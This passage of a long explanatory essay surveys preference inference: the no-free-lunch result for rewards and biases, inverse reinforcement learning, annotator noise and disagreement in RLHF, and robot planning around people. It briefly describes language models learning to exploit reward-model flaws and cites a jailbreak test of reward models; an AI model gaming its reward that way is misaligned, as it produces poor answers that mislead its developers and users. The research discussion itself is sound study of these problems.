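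A common version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so if the minus signs add 10 bits, the reversed account would be about a thousand times less likely. But program length depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic operation finds the smallest number in a list instead of the largest, the reversed account could be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could even design a language in which the sensible account is the single symbol 0. They restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations have short programs, and acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

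In most uses of Occam's razor, the choice of language for describing hypotheses matters less as data accumulate, because the evidence eventually outweighs any fixed advantage the language gives one hypothesis. More data can't outweigh that advantage here, because both accounts predict every act equally well.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves simple degenerate explanations. Requiring only the planner or only the rewards to be simple fails because each of the three explanations has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But an observer could then combine them, explaining some of the commuter's turns by a fixed habit and the others by invented rewards.

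Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A sensible explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Explanations in which people never err, or always err as badly as possible, don't need this detail.

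That shows that the sensible explanation is long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, and that program also has to reproduce every effect of anchoring. If something like wants and a faulty planner produce people's behaviour, the shortest program might contain them. The degenerate explanations are built from that program, so they would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. The conjecture therefore seems much less secure than the theorem. The problem of reversed signs remains whether or not the conjecture is true.

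### Agreeing on what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption, but they consider it too strong because it leaves out systematic bias.

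People seem to manage without any such theory. If the commuter joins a queue of stationary cars and curses, most onlookers would say she had made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in their judgements of one another, but point out that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. This agreement is still encouraging for engineers, because it means there are shared assumptions for a machine to copy.

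But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. A machine that copied people's judgements would need a rule for whose to copy, and for whether to use judgements made before or after hearing the argument.

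An observer can also ask people what they want, but has to assume some link between what they say and what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is one more kind of behaviour, and someone who always did the opposite of what served her goals might also misreport them. Suppose the observer who was 92.5% sure that the commuter prefers the main road hears her say that she prefers the side road. If the observer assumes that such statements are true 90% of the time, whatever her planner, the probability that she prefers the main road falls to 58%. Speech can therefore be very informative, but the observer could never confirm the 90% figure by watching her drive.

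Evidence about what happens inside a person's brain would also need interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Instead of folding and conceding the money, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. Someone who could follow her reasoning would still have to assume what each pattern in her brain stands for to tell whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner.

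### Donuts and the vegetarian café

Some researchers avoid the theorem by considering only a short list of planners. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs, random noise and hyperbolic discounting, which shrinks a reward d steps away to

reward / (1 + kd)

where k sets how impatient the person is. Such a person may plan to do one thing and then do another. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 5 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 9. From where Alice starts, the nearest donut shop is three steps away and counts for 1.25, while the café is six steps away and counts for 1.29, so she sets off for the café. Her route passes another branch of the donut shop. At its door, the donut counts for the full 5 and the café, two steps further on, for only 3, so she goes in.

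Evans and colleagues call a person like Alice naive because she does not foresee the temptation. A sophisticated person with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

If Alice had only wanted a donut, she would have gone to the nearer branch instead of taking a detour. If we ignore noise and take the donut's value and k as known, her route implies that the café is worth between 8.75 and 15 to her. Below that range, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and above it, she would have resisted the donut. Alternatively, she may not have known that the nearer branch was open.

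Evans and colleagues used Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise. In one test, a simulated person ate donuts twice and went to the café once. Their model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

The people in this study judged invented characters. Of 50 participants who saw the same three outings, 54% thought that the person preferred the café. The stated margin of 7 points includes an even split, but if participants had simply counted choices, all of them would have said donuts. In another experiment, 120 participants knew from earlier outings that the character liked the café, and they rated temptation the best explanation of detours like Alice's.

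Using human judges as the standard is a normative assumption. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on people's skill at reading one another in familiar situations, and they list finding another standard as a priority. Their model also includes only a short list of errors, so it has to misattribute the effects of any other bias to something on that list.

### Learning the planner from data

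Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without a list. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, whose structure imitates the repeated calculation in the Bellman equation. Given a map and a set of rewards, the network outputs a policy. Because every step of the network is differentiable, an algorithm can also infer rewards from observed behaviour by adjusting them until the network's output matches that behaviour.

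To avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, since the person could take the worst option in all of them, so they added one of two assumptions. In one version, the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer rewards in the rest. In the other, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. A network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, and the algorithm then adjusts this learned planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

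The simulated people moved around small grids, and some were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Six types made no random errors, and the other six added Boltzmann noise to the same types. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward a machine would earn by planning perfectly for the rewards it had inferred. The table gives each group's average score as a share of the maximum.

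| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal choice | 96% | 48% |

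Learning the planner helped mainly by removing the need to know whether people were noisy. When no rewards were known, it did about as well as whichever standard assumption suited the group. When rewards were known, the gain was clearer, but only for noisy people.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases. That is true for people whose choices aren't noisy, for whom an exact calculation did much better even though it ignored their biases. But it is too pessimistic for people whose choices are noisy, for whom the exact calculation scored 48% and both learned planners scored over 85%. An exact Boltzmann planner might have done as well as the learned planners, but the study did not include one.

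The attempt to learn everything from scratch illustrates the theorem. For an optimal simulated person, this method predicted 72% of actions correctly on new maps with the same rewards, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. But a machine using its inferred rewards would have earned almost nothing. It scored the same 2.6% for every type of person, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with what anyone wanted. Choosing between the two methods by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one.

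### From simulated drivers to real people

Later work models more kinds of error. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) gives a general framework that includes planners with biased beliefs and limited capacity to process information. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) considers people who misunderstand how a robot works, so that their feedback on its behaviour misrepresents what they want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for reward functions that explain the behaviour of several imperfect people of differing skill.

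*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) took the rewards as known and inferred the errors. Its simulated drivers noticed only some of the objects on the road. A driver who overlooks ice will drive across it, and an observer who assumes full attention might conclude that she likes ice. The researchers tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could reproduce such a driver's behaviour by fitting her noise, her discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. It could not. She crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the best-fitting model mostly crossed one of them and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

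Behaviour can therefore be evidence against a wrong planner if the observer limits which rewards to consider. An observer who could assign any reward to each square of the road could probably have fitted this driver much better. Banerjee and colleagues recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each, in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. The surrounding cars followed the paths of real ones, but the study did not test human drivers or infer rewards along with biases, which the researchers left to future work.

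People may also err because they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone, such as a commuter new to the city, learn from experience which actions are rewarding. If the observer assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, guessing that her latest choice is the best one works well in the long run, but no method can reliably learn how much better it is than the others. If the observer instead assumes that she is a Boltzmann chooser with a known β, whose estimates of the rewards become accurate, the observer can also infer the differences in value from how often she makes each choice. These results are mathematical and depend on the assumed kind of learner.

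Some studies, such as Kim and colleagues' work on pedestrians and drivers, use real people. But nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so that work could not show whether the inferred rewards were right.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) told 12 participants what goals to have, so the researchers could check their results against those goals. A robot arm carrying coffee had to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table and avoid a laptop and a person. For each task, participants answered ten questions about which of two movements was better. Earlier teaching had neglected one of the objectives. The inferred rewards improved when the algorithm discarded what that teaching implied about the neglected objective. They also improved when participants were told which objective to concentrate on, and combining the two methods worked best.

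However, the researchers had supplied the errors as well as the goals. They specified for the algorithm which objective the teaching had neglected. The algorithm also relied on the assumption that people asked to focus on one objective would ignore the rest, but at least one participant preferred to balance them all.

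## How does inconsistent feedback affect language model training?

Companies that build chatbots also learn what people want by showing annotators two answers to the same question and asking which is better. The usual way to use these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the process into three stages. First, a developer takes a language model that predicts text and trains it further on good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first stage. Without the penalty, training can produce poor answers that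 score well by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

Comparisons are popular because judging two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but still rely on the same assumption about how annotators choose.

### The Boltzmann rule for two answers

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to a question, then

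P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. The developer looks for the rewards that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

The model assumes that all annotators share one reward function and that their preferences have a consistent order. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. It also assumes that errors become rarer as the gap in quality grows, from 27% at a gap of 1 to 5% at a gap of 3.

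### How often annotators change their answers

In a test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 pairs (68%). In some of the other pairs, they may have changed their judgment to "about the same" rather than preferring the other answer. People repeated 74% of the preferences they had first called strong and 59% of the slight ones. This fits the assumption that people make fewer errors when the gap between two answers is larger, but with so few people the difference could be chance.

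A reward model can predict people's choices more often than people repeat them, so a repeat rate of 68% is less alarming than it looks. As with survey answers, someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time repeats only 68% of their choices, but a model that always predicted the favourite would be right 80% of the time. The researchers' own reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, close to the 74% repeat rate. But people who repeat 74% of their choices could be picking their favourite 85% of the time, so a perfect model might reach 85%.

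AI judges are inconsistent too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, changed about 14% of their verdicts when researchers repeated a comparison. The changes were concentrated in a few questions. Each model gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the 29 questions, but on the least consistent question its verdicts were close to coin tosses.

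### How often annotators disagree with one another

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) covers two public datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. They disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement can be lower when the question is a matter of taste. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, any two of the three raters chose the same winner 58% of the time on average.

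Some of this disagreement is noise. Two people who both prefer answer A, and who each pick it 80% of the time, will disagree on 32% of occasions. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to separate this from lasting differences between people:

lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between annotators − annotators' disagreement with themselves)

Suppose two different annotators disagree 42% of the time, and the same annotator, asked again, gives a different answer 32% of the time. The lasting disagreement is then 0.2, on a scale where 0 means all annotators have the same tendencies and 1 means half always choose A and the other half always choose B.

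If labels are anonymous and each annotator sees a question only once, developers cannot tell why annotators disagree. An even split between answers A and B could mean that everyone is guessing, that two groups have firm and opposite views, or that nobody has a preference but the form requires one. A developer might average the labels if people are guessing, but train a chatbot to adapt to its user if there are two groups. Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking the same annotators a question repeatedly identifies lasting disagreement, and that a "no preference" option shows how many people were forced to choose. They tested this only on simulated data, and their formula assumes that annotators do not repeat their earlier answer from memory.

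### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose 20% of labels are reversed at random. An answer that would have won 73% of comparisons now wins 64%. It still ranks above the alternative, but the reward gap the developer infers shrinks from 1 to 0.57. With enough labels the developer will still identify the better answer, but doing so takes nearly three times as many.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed labels in a well-known dataset and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of labels reversed, a reward model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank faster. The gap halved at 16% reversed labels for a small model and at 33% for a larger one. Wu reasonably worries that developers who check only accuracy would miss this damage. However,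 the Bradley-Terry model predicts a smaller gap from random flips, and a smaller gap does not by itself put answers in the wrong order.

Consistent errors do more harm than random ones. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that were closest in quality, the reward models learned almost nothing useful, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. People are most likely to err on close pairs, but this experiment may overstate the harm their errors do in RLHF. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while an annotator who merely guessed on close pairs would get about half of them right.

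When each annotator is more likely than not to make the same mistake, adding annotators makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of missing the error in a confident but false answer and preferring that answer to a correct one. A majority of 11 annotators will choose the false answer 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 will choose it 98% of the time.

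The wording of a question can lead annotators to make the same errors, because they all read the same words. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 people rated how harmful two pairs of prompts were on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing but used different words, and the average rating shifted by 17.7 points. This evidence is weak because only one of the two shifts was statistically significant, and only about 13% of participants reportedly shifted by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average.

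Wu also tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their choices. Fifty people picked the better of two answers and then explained their choice. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected when asking for the explanation. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected answer for its accuracy. The result is a good reason to distrust annotators' explanations, but it is weaker evidence against their original choices, because people can choose carefully between two unfamiliar texts and still forget which one they picked.

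### Faults that are hard to see

Annotators may also have too little time to find what matters in an answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting β differ from one pair of answers to the next:

log odds of choosing A over B = b + β × (r(A) − r(B))

Here β is high when the difference between the answers is easy to spot, and b is a default tendency, such as favouring the answer in a familiar format. If annotators split evenly, the two answers may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that few people notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in reward. This matters for safety because the faults in a subtly misleading answer are hard to spot. Halving β quadruples the minimum number of labels needed to tell which answer is better, and no number of labels is enough if β is zero.

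Uneven attention can also produce the wrong ranking of answers even when most annotators judge every pair correctly. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C.

| Pair | True gap in reward | How often the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% |

Annotators might easily spot C's mistake beside B, which gives the correct figure in the same place, but often miss it beside A, which is organised differently. If they compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

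Records of how annotators read provide some evidence about their attention. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Careful reading may produce better labels, or easier pairs of answers may produce both the agreement and the different way of reading.

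### Preferences that go in circles

A group can have circular preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. As *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains, no reward model can represent this pattern. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair, but the actual split is 67% to 33%.

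*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) says that a single annotator's preferences can also be circular, because the annotator may judge different comparisons on different qualities. Someone might prefer response A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone, and C to A for its brevity.

Xing measured circularity in 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance would produce on average. The excess is probably real (p = 0.008), but it has little effect on predictions. After allowing for chance, giving each chatbot a single score adds only about 0.0013 bits of log loss per vote. Xing notes that pooling votes from many people and questions can create cycles, so the result does not show that limited attention caused them.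 Pooling might also hide larger cycles among answers to particular questions.

### How pooling can pick the wrong winner

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's data. It includes who the annotator is, what mood they are in and which instructions they were following. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data in which annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

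Borda count of A = the average, over all the other answers, of the probability that A is preferred

This explains the mistaken ranking in Xing's example, where B's Borda count is 64% and A's is 60%.

The Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which a large group slightly prefers answer 2 and a small group finds it offensive.

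| | Value to 90% of people | Value to 10% of people | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |

If each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, people in the large group choose answer 2 62% of the time, and people in the small group almost never do. The large group makes up 90% of people, so answer 2 wins about 0.9 × 62% = 56% of all comparisons. A reward model trained on the pooled choices therefore scores answer 2 higher even though its average value is lower, and collecting more labels from the same people would not change this.

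Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine the same problem in a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less. This would slightly please most users but badly hurt the few who need the money.

Adding an answer that nobody likes best can also change the winner. Suppose one of two equally large groups values answer 1 at 6 and answer 2 at 1, while the other values them at 3 and 9. Answer 2 has the higher average value, 5 against 4.5, and narrowly wins. A third answer, worth 2 to everyone, usually loses to answer 1 in both groups but usually beats answer 2 in the first group. Adding it brings the Borda counts (average win rates against the other answers) to 68% for answer 1 and 57% for answer 2, so answer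 1 wins.

However, pooling is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks answers by their average value if hidden context varies the value of every answer independently and in the same way, as ordinary noise might. They also prove that when some answers matter far more to some people than to others, no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

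Average value is not obviously the right goal either. It requires measuring different people's preferences on a common scale, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving great weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count.

### Finding out who wants what

Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that identifying the types of annotator in a mixed population requires rankings of three or more answers, so a developer who has only comparisons of two answers can't find the groups and treat them separately.

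Populations with different preferences can produce the same data when each person compares only one pair of answers. In one population, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so their data look identical. Asking each person to rank all three answers would tell the populations apart, but this takes more of an annotator's time than choosing between two.

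Response times could supply some of the missing information about how much people care. If the people who dislike answer 2 reject it instantly while its supporters hesitate, that suggests the dislike is stronger. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together can reveal a population's average preference, even when the annotators are anonymous. The proof assumes that all annotators need the same amount of evidence before they decide, so unusually cautious annotators would seem to care less than they do.

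### What the remedies give up

Some researchers estimate how reliable each annotator is. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) give each annotator their own β, which can be negative. A positive β means the annotator's choices tend to agree with the shared reward function, zero means they are uninformative, and a negative β means the algorithm should reverse them. In simulations where most annotators were reliable, the method correctly determined which way to read the labels about 99% of the time. It also outperformed earlier methods on four simulated robot-control tasks. Other researchers have developed similar methods for language models.

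The method needs a reliable majority because flipping the sign of every reward and every annotator's number would fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity in behaviour generally. The method also still assumes that all annotators share one reward function. If a minority had the opposite tastes to the majority, the algorithm would treat its members as saboteurs and count each of their votes in favour of the answer they disliked.

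Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that gave each answer a range of possible scores. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The data didn't show which criterion each annotator had used. The scores varied more when the researchers combined the two kinds of labels, so the model had detected the conflict.

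They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time when the researchers used its average scores, but only 13% of the time when they judged each answer by the bottom of its range of scores. It picked the more helpful answer to ordinary questions 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Judging answers by the bottom of their range can also penalise any answer that people disagree about. For example, advice about Pell Grants could lose points because a few students value it so highly.

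General preference models directly predict the probability that one answer beats another, instead of giving each answer a single reward, so they can represent circular preferences. Raheja and Pochhi describe a version called Nash learning from human feedback, in which the developer looks for a policy whose answers beat any other policy's answers at least half the time. For the three annotators with circular preferences, that policy gives each answer a third of the time.

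A general preference model still has to be flexible enough to learn cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reports that a version describing each answer with only two numbers failed to learn the cycles in artificial training data. General preference models also give the developer no overall score for an answer, and they do not measure how strongly people feel. In the example with the offensive answer, such a model would still choose answer 2, which wins 56% of comparisons.

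Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to change how people answer so that the preference model fits them better. They study tasks with several steps, where people can judge what is better by partial return or by regret. Partial return measures the rewards collected along the way, while regret measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. For example, someone who wins the lottery has a better outcome than someone who loses, but both may have made a bad decision by buying a ticket. An algorithm that assumes people use one measure will infer the wrong preferences from people who use the other.

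Participants learned the rewards in a simple delivery game and then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers tried to steer some towards partial return and others towards regret.

| Method | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each route's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
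| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Yes | Slightly, but not significantly |

Displaying the measure is only a demonstration, because it requires already knowing the rewards that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Changing the question is much more practical. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people towards partial return.

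The algorithm usually learned better rewards from the steered answers, except in the group that learned to calculate partial return and stayed in the same game. That group's answers fitted the assumed model much better than those of untrained people, but the algorithm still inferred poor rewards from them. The researchers attribute this to partial return itself, which can leave the rewards underdetermined.

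Training annotators takes time and effort, and people who had to calculate regret before switching games reported more trouble concentrating. The approach does not address lasting differences in what people want. It may also matter less for ordinary chatbot training than for AI agents that carry out long tasks, because chatbot annotators usually judge a single answer, where the two measures largely coincide.

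## How do machines plan around people they cannot predict?

Suppose the commuter has arrived at work and is walking down a corridor towards a delivery robot. Her office is on the north side, so she will probably keep to the north and leave room for the robot on the south. But she might cross over to read a noticeboard, and the robot has to choose a side before it can tell whether she will.

Most planners for robots that move around people run in a loop. The robot predicts where a person could be over the next few seconds and chooses a path based on that prediction. It follows the path for a fraction of a second, observes what the person did, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control or receding horizon control. A wrong prediction does no harm if the robot can correct it in time to get out of the way.

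A robot may have too little time to avoid a person who changes course. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a small drone flying through a room in which someone is walking. In their planner's model, the drone moves sideways at up to 0.25 metres a second, the person walks at about 1 metre a second, and a collision occurs whenever the drone enters a 30 cm square centred on the person. A drone directly in her path needs 0.6 seconds to move 15 cm sideways and clear the square, and she walks 60 cm in that time. The square also extends 15 cm in front of her, so if she turns towards the drone from less than about 75 cm away, it cannot dodge sideways in time, however often it replans.

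Planners differ mainly in what they calculate about the person.

| Kind of planning | What the robot calculates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Every place she could reach | Often leaves no safe path |
| Probabilistic | How likely she is to be in each place | Unsafe if the human model is overconfident |
| Confidence-aware | The same, adjusted for how well the model has predicted her so far | Reacts only after a surprise |
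| Interactive | How she would respond to each path the robot could take | Unsafe if she responds differently |

### Guarding against every move

A worst-case planner rejects any path that the person could block. The drone had to stay inside an area 3.66 metres square. A person standing at the centre could reach any point in it within 2.6 seconds, while the drone would need more than 14 seconds to cross it, so no route across was safe in the worst case. Hovering wasn't safe either, because the person could walk into the drone.

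In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a similar paralysis in crowds, which they called the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains that a robot predicting each person's path separately becomes less certain of every path the further ahead it looks. In a dense crowd, every route forward soon passes through somewhere a person might be. The robot then stops or swerves, although a way through usually exists. Swerving can be dangerous, and in one run a robot hit a wall while trying to make room for people.

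Trautman argues that predicting each person more precisely works in a sparse crowd but fails in a dense one. Suppose several people are walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot, filling a corridor. Even if the robot knew exactly where each would go in its absence, it would find no way through. A person can get through such a group because the others move aside, and a robot that predicts people separately doesn't account for this. The argument is convincing, and it means that some planning failures have nothing to do with how random people are.

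### Accepting a small risk

A probabilistic planner ignores what is sufficiently unlikely. It chooses

the path with the lowest cost for which P(collision) ≤ 1%

The robot might minimize a combination of distance and time, and Fisac and colleagues set the limit at 1%. The probabilities usually come from the Boltzmann rule. Suppose keeping north is worth 1 more to the commuter than crossing to the south. With β at 10, her predicted chance of crossing is 1 in 22,000, so the robot passes on the south side. With β at 0.05, the chance is 49%, so the robot waits. The decision changes at a β of about 4.6, where the chance is 1%.

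This lets the robot move, but the 1% is only as accurate as the human model. Suppose someone has spilled coffee on the north side and the robot's sensors have missed it. The commuter will certainly cross, but a planner with β fixed at 10 calculates the chance as 1 in 22,000. Replanning helps less than it should, because the model attributes her first step south to chance and gives the next one the same tiny probability.

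Shortcuts in the calculation can also understate the risk. To save time, Fisac and colleagues treated the risk of a whole path as equal to the risk at its most dangerous moment. If a path had ten moments with independent risks of 0.9%, the total risk would be 8.6%, but the planner would calculate 0.9% and accept the path. The gap is smaller in practice, because a person's position at one moment largely determines where she is at the next. Fisac and colleagues also rely on the robot to change course if the risk rises.

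Their planner does use the worst case for the drone's own motion. Wind or inertia can push a drone off its planned path, so the planner surrounds the path with a box that is certain to contain the drone and checks the whole box for collisions. This is practical because engineers can put a firm limit on how far a drone drifts, whereas a box certain to contain a moving person would have to cover the whole room.

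### Losing confidence after a surprise

Fisac and colleagues' main idea was to stop treating β as a fact about the person. They treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model is predicting her at the moment, and they call it model confidence. The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of several values of β and updates them after every action it observes:

new b(β) = P(action | β) × old b(β) / Σ P(action | β′) × old b(β′)

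The sum runs over every β′ the robot considers. The robot then predicts her next move by averaging the predictions for each β, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose the delivery robot considers only β = 10 and β = 0.05, and initially gives each a 50% probability. At every step, the commuter can keep north, as the model predicts, or veer south.

| What the robot has observed | Probability that β = 10 | Predicted chance that her next step is south |
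|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 24% |
| 3 steps north | 88% | 6% |
| 6 steps north | 98% | 0.9% |
| 6 steps north, then 1 south | 0.5% | 49% |

After six expected steps the risk is below 1%, so the robot starts to pass on the south side. If the person then takes a single step south, the robot loses its confidence, because that step is about 10,000 times as likely under the low β as under the high one. The real system used about ten values of β. It also gradually gave less weight to old observations, so that it could respond when a person's behaviour changed.

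Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replaying each walk while a simulated drone flew to its own destination. They compared this adaptive drone with drones whose β was fixed at 10 or 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal that the drones knew about, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drones didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two, which came closer to people. In the last setting, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

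The drone with the low β came closer to people at the coffee spill than the adaptive one did, even though it should have been the most cautious. This may be because a low β describes someone wandering aimlessly, whose steps largely cancel out. After 16 half-metre steps in random directions, a person is typically about 2 metres from where she started, while someone walking steadily has gone 8 metres. Lowering β therefore prepares a robot better for random movement than for a person heading purposefully towards something missing from its map.

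The experiment had other limits. Both fixed values were extreme, and a moderate one might have done nearly as well as the adaptive method. The people were recordings, so they could not react to the drone. This matches the planner's assumption that people ignore the robot, but it doesn't show how well the method works when people react. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) develops the approach further by using faster hardware for the calculation.

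### Counting on the person to react

People in corridors usually do react. If the robot moves to the south side early, the commuter will probably see it and stay on the north. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner for driverless cars that makes use of such reactions. For each plan r that the car could follow, the planner works out the driver's best response and then chooses the plan with the best result for the car:

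response(r) = the action h that maximises R_driver(r, h)

plan = the r that maximises R_car(r, response(r))

The driver and the car each have a reward function, R_driver and R_car. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer R_driver from demonstrations in a simulator. The planner assumes that the driver responds to the car's plan without trying to influence it. This avoids an endless regress in which each side tries to predict how the other will respond to its predictions, as in the contest between Scriven's predictor and avoider.

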